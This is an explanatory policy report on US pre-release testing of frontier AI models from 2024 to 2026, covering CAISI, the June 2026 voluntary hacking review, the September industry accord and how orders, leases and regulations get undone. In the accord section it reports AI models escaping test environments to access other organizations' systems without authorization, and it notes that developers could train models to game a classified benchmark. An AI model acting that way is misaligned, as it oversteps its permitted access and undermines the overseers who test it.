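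CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased advanced models, but the total also includes tests of models already on the market, and NIST did not give a separate figure for tests before release. NIST also did not explain what counts as one evaluation, which could be several weeks of work by specialists or a quick run of automated questions.

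The voluntary system also had gaps. Meta, for example, develops its own large models but does not appear in either the 2024 or the May 2026 announcement.

Rozen found that the Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week of publishing it. The old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's homepage. The department did not immediately explain the removal. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement.

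### The end of NSM-25

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance." He addressed it to 15 officials, including the secretaries of defense and energy but not the secretary of commerce. The published text does not mention CAISI, but it calls for a classified annex, which could assign the institute a role that outsiders cannot see.

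CAISI lost the presidential instruction to lead unclassified testing, the annual report to the president, and the other agencies' duty to share their results with it. Some similar work went to other agencies. The NSA and the director of national intelligence are to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies are to form security partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint exercises where they attack models to find flaws.

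The directive did not ban CAISI from testing. It left each department's legal powers intact, and Lutnick's June 2025 instructions remained in effect. But those instructions are easier to change than a presidential memorandum, since a commerce secretary can issue new ones without the president's signature.

The administration's reasons had little to do with testing models before release. The White House's *Fact Sheet* criticized NSM-25 for imposing "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single suppliers. Both criticisms concern the government's own use of AI, which was a major subject of Biden's memorandum. CAISI's testing duties seem to have ended with the rest of the memorandum, much as the lease condition ended in July 2025 with Biden's clean-power rules.

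### The halt to public reports

At about the same time, in early June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while they carried out Trump's June 2026 order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The order gave other agencies the lead in a new review process.

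The officials had a real security concern, because a detailed report on what a model can do could help people misuse it. Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was also expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. But some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on June 26. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's results and that American businesses use its DeepSeek reports to avoid insecure Chinese models. The halt is hardest to justify for those reports, because anyone can download the models and run similar tests. A narrower rule could have held back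 dangerous details and let the institute publish the rest.

ABC News reported in November that the institute had still not resumed publishing. Neither the companies nor the public can see the full results across developers, so outsiders have no good way to check whether the testing is rigorous or whether companies act on it.

### Money and leadership in late 2026

The institute's annual budget was $10 million in both 2024 and 2026. Over that time, the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five, and the institute also began testing foreign models. Even if it spent its entire budget on the five companies, it would have $2 million a year for each.

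The institute's parent body, NIST, was also under pressure. In April 2026 the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by $993 million, Government Executive (2026) reported. The White House cited wasteful spending on climate-related teaching materials, which is unrelated to model testing, but a much smaller NIST would probably have fewer staff and less equipment to lend to the institute.

Leadership was a bigger problem that year. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then reversed the decision (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Axios reported that he was out after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as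 acting head. Raman still held both jobs in November.

Burns's removal may have stemmed from the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose. The Washington Post's sources linked the removal to this dispute, according to the Chinese financial journalist 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. If they are right, the government chose who would test every company's models on the basis of a dispute with one of them. The removal also makes recruitment harder, since many of the best candidates have worked for an AI developer.

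In autumn 2026 the institute became CAISSI. The "super intelligence" in its full name is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the new name does not imply that the institute now studies only systems far beyond human ability.

### Independence or influence

A plan reported in October 2026 would move three CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters reported that a White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

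Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings about dangerous models to please the industry. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such decisions. For cars, the federal road safety agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets standards, so buyers can see how a car performed. Nobody outside the government can compare AI models this way if CAISI's results stay secret.

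Others think the institute would gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. This is plausible because CAISI was easy to ignore within the Commerce Department. In June 2026, as 张 reports, the department used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the order later that month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. CAISI played no central role, even though its job was to assess such risks.

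The case for keeping the institute at the Commerce Department would be stronger if the department had protected the institute's independence. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute around April. The order to stop publishing came two months later. A formal move would therefore partly confirm control that the White House already had.

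It would still carry a risk for the testing. Companies hand over unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, because they expect technical staff to examine them. A company in a dispute with the White House might be less willing to do that if the testers reported to the officials involved in the dispute. The promised benefits are less certain than this risk, since Congress decides the institute's budget and there was no sign by early November that it had grown. A permanent director and a rule protecting publication would probably help the institute more than a change in whom it reports to.

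### How durable the institute has been

The institute's weakest point is its legal force. The department created it by announcement, no company has a binding duty to cooperate, and Trump has withdrawn the presidential memorandum that set out the institute's tasks. Bills in Congress would give it a firmer legal basis.

The voluntary agreements have been used much more than Biden's lease condition, which had full legal force but was never applied. The institute kept testing through a change of president, a new name and the revocation of the 2023 order, and it signed agreements with three more companies. The figure of 40 evaluations dates from May 2026, before officials stopped the public reports, so there is less evidence of testing in the second half of the year.

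CAISI had access to unreleased models and to experts from across the government, which funding alone could not provide, but a small budget, staff departures and a part-time acting head limited its capacity. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more generally that the administration has weakened the agencies it would need to oversee AI. That criticism applies more to the institute's management than to its testing arrangements, which grew under the same administration.

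### Why the agreements lasted without compute

None of the announced agreements offered companies land, chips or electricity in return for testing. Axios had expected CAISI to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but the testing continued. There are three compatible explanations for the continued testing, though it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

National security gave a Republican administration its own reason to keep the program. Lutnick could drop the work on civil rights and content authentication while keeping tests for cyberattacks and weapons, and the alarm over Mythos in 2026 made those tests look more useful. The drawback of this justification was that once officials saw the results as sensitive security information, it was natural for them to restrict publication and give more of the work to intelligence agencies.

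The companies had their own reasons to take part. In 2024 an agreement let them show lawmakers they were cooperating while California considered binding rules. They also get free advice from government specialists, including people with classified knowledge. OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI in June 2026, which suggests it did not find the testing a burden. Companies could lose interest if a test threatened to delay an important launch, especially if a competitor had no agreement.

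Finally, the agreements were voluntary, so they did not conflict with Trump's promise to remove burdens on AI companies, and officials who wanted to deregulate had nothing to repeal. Their survival shows that cooperative companies kept cooperating, but not that the agreements would work if a developer refused to hand over a dangerous model or ignored what the testers found. In the Anthropic case of June 2026, the government used its export-control powers instead of relying on the agreements.

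## Voluntary review of frontier models before release in 2026

In June 2026, ten months after revoking Biden's testing condition, Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to give the government their most capable models before release. The order applies wherever a company trains its models, so it could cover developers on private land, whom Biden's lease clause did not cover. But no company has to take part, and the review concerns only hacking.

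### Why the White House became interested

The main reason for the voluntary review was Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in spring 2026. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defenses as models like Mythos exposed serious weaknesses.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took on an unusually large role in AI policy after Mythos. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests this may be why the order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a job that would more naturally go to a cybersecurity agency.

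Officials were already making decisions about individual models. On April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations, according to the law firm Jones Walker. CAISI signed testing agreements with three more companies in early May. It was also forming an interagency task force for classified evaluations, Tech Policy Press reported. An order would have formalized some of this activity.

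Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. Days before the planned signing, the activist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

### The draft withdrawn on May 21

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead."

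David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had objected to the order directly to Trump. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also relays Politico's more mundane explanation that the top chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies.

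Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change was that the government could have a model for up to 30 days before other outsiders got it, down from up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

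A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the system voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also reportedly pushed for the clause that rules out licensing. But the withdrawn draft was already voluntary and contained that clause word for word, so if Sacks won those two points, he did so before May 21. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the final order a minor win for the industry and thought Sacks had lost the larger fight.

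The shorter window did reduce the number of models the government would be reviewing at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. With 90-day reviews, the government could have had all six under review at the same time, compared with about two with 30-day reviews.

### How section 3 works

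Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult the White House and NIST, among others. The process has four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking.
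2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property are to protect the developer.
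4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on October 1 and to the public in November. It asks the government in August whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides that it is, officials could have access from September 1 and could help choose which banks get the model in October. Those banks would then have about a month to find and fix flaws in their systems before criminals could use the same model to look for those flaws. Under the May draft, officials could have had access from July 3.

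The developer could refuse at any step. It could also offer the model for only two days, since 30 days is a maximum. The order has no provision for cases where officials find a serious danger, so the developer could release the model anyway.

The window comes before the release to trusted partners. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes it as 30 days before public release, which understates how long the government's head start over the public could be. In the example, officials could get the model at least two months before the public does.

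The government also wants defenders to use covered models. Under Section 2, CISA is to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. Designation places no restriction on a model and may bring customers to its developer.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw Mythos and another model.

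That case could lead a developer to cooperate to avoid similar treatment, or make it hesitate to give officials evidence that could justify a similar order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects compliance with the voluntary review.

### Comparison with the lease clause

| | Lease clause, January 2025 | Section 3, June 2026 |
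|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company owns or operates a frontier data center on leased federal land | A developer asks for a review and the model passes a classified threshold |
| Models in scope | Models that the company develops, runs or stores at the site, or handles through work there | Models with advanced hacking ability, wherever the company trains them |
| Risks in scope | National-security and other significant risks | Hacking |
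| Compulsion | Signing a testing memorandum is a term of the lease | None |
| Tester | AISI | No single tester named; the NSA's director decides which models count |
| Timing | None set | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

The June order fixes two weaknesses of the lease clause. Under the order, the government deals directly with the developer rather than through a landlord such as Brookfield, and the order provides for access before release. It also invites companies to hand over the model itself, which the 2023 order did not.

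The review is much narrower in scope than Biden's clause, however. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, whereas Biden's clause would have covered such a model at a federal site.

The order mentions NIST but not CAISI. In what appears to be a related move, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May agreements. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. Asked about CAISI's absence from the order, a White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort". CAISI could still do much of the testing, since the order does not specify which officials examine a model.

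### The unpublished framework and what companies have done

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and were discussing next steps. The subject had become more urgent by then because AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier. The White House had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News.

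Outsiders cannot tell which developers have submitted models, which models the NSA has designated or how long officials spent reviewing them. Five large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so many of them would probably accept a similar arrangement with the NSA, but this is a guess and does not show that the new process has examined any model.

Companies have reasons to hesitate before joining the voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to get closer help with security from defense and civilian agencies, but also to face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and earlier test results. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the confidentiality terms carefully before opting in. It also thinks non-American developers may be reluctant to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

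### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories for the companies were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text fills a single page, with the signatures on another. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes:

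- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

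The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and to make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They made the second promise in response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

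The accord covers more risks than the June order, but an auditor does the outside check, and Mascellino's summary describes no role for the government. An auditor can confirm that a company's safety team does what the company says it does. But finding out whether a model could provide dangerous information about nerve agents requires testing the model, sometimes with classified knowledge that few auditors would have.

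The signatories also differ from the companies that CAISI tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta signed, although neither of the institute's announcements of testing agreements had included it.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

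Politics probably influenced the timing of the pact, which was signed five weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that 73 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly, without making it conditional on the companies keeping their promises.

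On the same day, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, 2026). Basu reported that Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bessent and Vance are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It is unclear whether the Force replaces the proposed board.

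Trump said the purpose of the Super Intelligence Force is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

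None of this gives the Force a known role in testing, but two of its members have influence over the June order's review. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department is one of the three that designed the framework. Bessent was also reportedly among those in the administration who wanted Trump to sign the May draft. The Force could therefore push agencies to use the review, or spend its time on competition with China.

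### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will count as covered, and the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, as Ropes & Gray pointed out. The government can fairly reply that a detailed test of hacking ability could guide attackers, and that developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers.

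Secrecy about how officials choose trusted partners is harder to defend. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can fix its systems before its competitors can, so officials could use early access to favor some companies over others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish selection criteria based on what an organization does. Publishing such criteria would not reveal anything about how to attack a computer.

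In the same proposal, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is poor, nobody outside the process could notice. The director has to consult other officials, but they all work for the same president. Liu suggests that research centers the government funds but does not run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluations, while the agencies make the final decision.

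An extra assessor would take up time in a review that lasts 30 days at most. Liu replies that these centers already have secure facilities, expert staff and defense contracts. They could also check the benchmark itself between reviews, without delaying any model. This looks like the least burdensome of the proposed improvements, and it would not require the government to publish anything.

A deeper problem is that no developer has to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria cover too few models or if the review is too short to find the risks. The developer least willing to take part may be the one whose model most needs a review. Participants are also at a disadvantage, because a company that waits for officials may release its model later than a competitor that doesn't.

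Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that the main developers already cooperate and that making review mandatory would slow them all. Another possible answer is that participation may become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join, others may face informal pressure to do the same. Sacks gave this prospect as a reason to oppose the order, while people who want more testing would welcome it. But such pressure works poorly on a company willing to take the criticism, and the public cannot apply it without knowing who has joined.

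Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the May draft, including its 90-day window. Their main argument was that without an order, officials would still ask for access to models, but through back channels and on terms that varied from case to case. After a serious attack, they argued, the government would then improvise under pressure and probably overreach. This argument depends on the order producing stable, known rules. An unpublished framework provides some of that stability to companies that have seen the terms, but very little to the public.

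### Lasting policy or a response to Mythos

The administration's interest in testing predates Mythos. In July 2025, its AI Action Plan recommended evaluating frontier models, and CAISI kept testing through the following winter. Frazier and Rozenshtein regarded the draft order as largely an extension of CAISI's agreements, with a coordinating function added. The White House also saw no reversal. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among the achievements that led up to the order.

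The president's own involvement followed the threats much more closely. The Action Plan had listed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons alongside cyberattacks, but the June order covers only hacking, the danger Mythos had just demonstrated. The accord came after a series of incidents in which models broke into other organizations' systems. Even so soon after Mythos, objections from one former official delayed the order by twelve days.

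Routine testing seems to last without a visible threat because it costs little and few people object to it. So far, a president has backed something more formal only after a scare. Testing models before release is supposed to find dangers before they appear in use, so a scare is a poor basis for it. This pattern also leaves the future of the June review uncertain, because the government has not yet had to keep it going through a year without a scare.

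If the Department of Energy had made testing a condition of a 30-year lease while officials were worried about Mythos, the tenant would still have to test after the worry had passed. The June order, by contrast, offers companies no land, power or chips, so a developer that loses interest in the review would forfeit none of these by withdrawing.

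## How easily an order, a contract or a regulation can be undone

The government and a company can agree to remove a condition from a 30-year lease, even though the lease itself can outlast several presidents. An executive order is easier to end because the president can revoke it alone. A regulation usually takes the longest to repeal, although officials can stop enforcing it whenever they choose. Biden left conditions on AI and chip companies in all three forms, and the Trump administration undid parts of each between January 2025 and November 2026.

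### How long executive orders last

A president can end an order by signing another one, without warning, public comment or stated reasons, and the change can take effect the same day. This mainly requires staff time, and revoking an order takes less of it than rewriting one. *Between Two Fires*, an academic manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, argues that drafting extensive new text takes more coordination between agencies than rejecting an order outright. Fewer than 1 percent of the amendments that presidents made between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote an order. The extra work of rewriting may help explain why Trump revoked the January 2025 order in one sentence instead of cutting the clean-power terms and keeping the rest.

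Most orders survive, though presidents later revoked 31 percent of those issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21 percent, according to the same manuscript. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017) tried to explain which orders presidents revoke. She used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of revocation changes over an order's life. Data on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 supported her theory that revocation depends on both the order's fixed features and the political climate it later faces.

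Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked this work using about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. They found 20 revocations missing from the original data and 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president. Correcting these errors changed the results little. But by adding or removing statistical controls, they could get a positive effect, a negative effect or none for each of the main political factors. The effect of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the one now in office was the most consistent.

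According to the paper, the kind of order also matters. Some orders directly produce results that a successor cannot easily reverse, such as a sale of land or a release of secret documents. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others. By the paper's rules, the January 2025 order would probably count as easy to reverse, since it told two departments to lease land but did not itself lease any. A signed lease would have been harder to undo, but Trump acted before any was signed.

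These averages understate the risk to an order today. In their first years in office, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. In the first year of his second term, Trump revoked 104 of Biden's 162 orders, or about 64 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). An official who puts a safety condition in an order now should expect the order to be revoked if the other party wins the next election.

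Counts of revocations can mislead, however. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. Lowande and Poznansky point out that most of these orders had already served their purpose, so revoking them changed almost nothing. An order can also remain in force without producing the intended results, as the January 2025 order did for six months when it led to no leases.

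Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* reports that orders made during conflict with Congress tend to last longer, because they are of higher quality and command more agreement. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when Biden signed the January 2025 order, so the order should have had that advantage. But Biden was about to leave office and had little reason to seek a compromise that Republicans would later defend.

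An order is also harder to undo when a group benefits from it. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of presidential orders, explains how an order can outlast the president who issued it by strengthening the interest groups it favors, which then soften the opposition. The testing condition had created no such group by July 2025. No company held a site, and the testing institute had gained no staff or money from the leases. Even if companies had held sites, they would have defended their use of the land rather than the testing condition.

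### What a signed contract protects

A lease draws its force from the agreement itself and from the statute that lets the department lease land. Revoking the order that inspired a term therefore does not remove the term. The government has several other ways to do that:

- It can agree with the company to amend the contract.
- It can waive the term, which means giving up its right to insist on it.
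- It can leave the term in place and never enforce it.
- It can use a clause that lets it end the whole contract.
- It can break the contract and face a claim for damages.

Only the first requires the company's consent. Contract law mainly helps a company when the government takes away something it promised, as the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) illustrates.

The case came out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators encouraged healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward the capital they had to hold as a cushion against losses. Congress tightened the capital rules in 1989, and the regulators could no longer keep their promise. Institutions that fell short of the new rules sued for breach of contract, and the Supreme Court held the government liable.

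The government had argued that a contract cannot limit Congress's power to change the law unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Justice David Souter replied in the lead opinion that these contracts did not limit that power and settled only who would bear the cost if the law changed. The Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar* calls this the "risk-shifting component" of a contract, which a court can enforce without blocking anything Congress does.

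An AI company could rely on *Winstar* if, for example, the government promised it a site for 30 years, accepted the risk of later changes in the law, and then took the site back. The company could seek damages, though it might not get the site back.

The case is much less helpful to someone who wants testing to continue, because a testing clause is a duty the company owes the government. If officials stop insisting on it, the company loses nothing and has no reason to sue. A resident near the data center or a researcher worried about dangerous models may have lost something, but neither signed the lease, so a court would probably dismiss their suit unless the lease gave outsiders a right to enforce it.

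Termination clauses weaken the company's position further. Many federal contracts let the government end them "for convenience", meaning without any fault by the company, and limit what the government must then pay. A developer borrowing billions of dollars would try to keep such a clause out of a land lease.

### What happened to the CHIPS Act awards

The Commerce Department had awarded 19 semiconductor companies $30.7 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022 by January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The awards came with conditions on matters such as child care, labor and profits, and with limits on expansion in certain foreign countries.

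Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025. Axios' *Commerce floats changes to CHIPS Act* (2025) reported that Congress was unlikely to repeal it, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was looking for ways to remove terms the administration considered "woke". One recipient, GlobalWafers, said the Commerce Department had told it that conditions conflicting with Trump's orders and policies were under review in all the direct funding agreements (Tom's Hardware, *White House reviewing CHIPS Act awards, upcoming payments possibly delayed*). Trump's orders could not rewrite the signed contracts, but they guided officials on which terms to renegotiate. Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) reported that by June Lutnick had publicly confirmed the renegotiations.

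The department amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the changes in *Semiconductors* (2026).

| Condition | Main source of the duty | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Child care for employees | Award agreements, under the act's broader call for investment in workers | Removed in some of the amendments to nine companies' workforce terms |
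| Other workforce duties | Partly the act, partly the agreements | Intel released from those that the law did not require |
| Profit sharing above a threshold | Award agreements | Removed for two projects and revised for a third |
| Construction and production milestones | Award agreements | Unmet milestones removed for Intel's six projects; dates changed for two other companies |
| Limits on expansion in certain foreign countries | The act | Still in force for Intel |
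| Limits on research and licensing with certain foreign entities | The act | Still in force for Intel |

Of the amended agreements, Intel's changed the most. Intel (2025) announced on August 22, 2025, that the government would pay it about $8.9 billion in total, some of it earlier than planned. Five days later the company received $5.7 billion, and the government got shares and the right to buy more. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, shows that besides the terms in the table, the department dropped most of its other restrictions. GAO found that Intel no longer has to report progress on the milestones the department removed.

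According to GAO, the government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel was worth $8.9 billion at the time of the deal and about $44.6 billion in July 2026. But in the exchange, the government gave up its contractual means of making Intel finish particular projects by particular dates. Both parties to the contract wanted the deal, so neither had a reason to challenge it.

Companies had a strong incentive to amend their agreements because the department still held much of their money, and refusing risked a long dispute over the next payment. As late as April 2026, the department had paid out only about 42 percent of the direct funding. A federal landlord loses some of this leverage once a tenant has moved in, although the tenant may still need permits or approval for a sublease.

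Terms set by the act itself were the hardest to negotiate away. Intel still cannot use the money for dividends or share buybacks, and it may have to repay some or all of its awards if it breaches the remaining conditions. A testing requirement set by statute would be similarly protected, which is one advantage of the bills now before Congress.

A statute does not guarantee that officials will carry out their own part, though. Congress also required the department to set up semiconductor research programs. The department canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided for them, and GAO found that it had no detailed plan for meeting the legal requirements. The experience of three recipients shows how much an agency can do without the other side's consent:

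- The department declared its $7.4 billion agreement with Natcast, a nonprofit running a national research center, void on the ground that Natcast's creation had violated federal law. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September 2025.
- It terminated a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation for convenience in December 2025. Officials said the award did not fit the administration's priorities.
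- It stopped paying a third recipient, which had a chip-packaging award, for milestones completed from May 2025 onward. That recipient stopped work in February 2026.

GAO estimated that the change of approach to the research center meant losing at least two years of planning and spending $64.1 million on closing costs. That is more expensive than revoking an order, but the department went ahead anyway.

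### How a regulation ends

To make a regulation, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, and then issues a final rule that responds to the main objections. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers or gave poor reasons. Repealing a regulation normally takes the same steps. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not justified the change.

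Repealing a regulation often takes more than a year, but an agency can skip public comment when it has "good cause", for example in an emergency. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) recounts that in April 2025 Trump told agencies to use this exception to repeal certain regulations that the administration considered unlawful. Congress can also cancel a new rule through a fast-track procedure, which puts rules from the last months of a presidency at particular risk.

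The Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed in September 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to the department every quarter. The proposal relied mainly on the 2023 order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. When Trump revoked the order 131 days after the proposal appeared, the act remained in force, but the White House was no longer asking for the rule. The department did not have to repeal anything, because a proposed rule does not bind companies.

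The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule on January 15, 2025, the day after Biden signed the order on AI infrastructure. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. It also set security conditions for foreign data centers seeking standing permission to receive large numbers of chips. Both the rule and the testing condition used access to computing power to influence how companies protected and used their models, but only the rule was already part of the Code of Federal Regulations when Trump took office.

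Most companies had to comply by May 15, 2025. Two days earlier the department announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement later. Companies could ignore the rule, although it was still law.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department could refuse to enforce the regulation without telling Congress. A year after the press release, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the blanket refusal was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies can decide which violations to pursue first, but found that this policy changed companies' obligations in practice because it covered every company and had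 no end date.

GAO cannot make a department enforce a rule, and the administration did not change its position, but GAO's opinion left companies less certain that they were legally safe. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case under the export law, so a company that relied on the press release still had to consider its legal exposure. Such a company might comply with parts of an unenforced rule as a precaution, especially if it expected the other party to win the next election.

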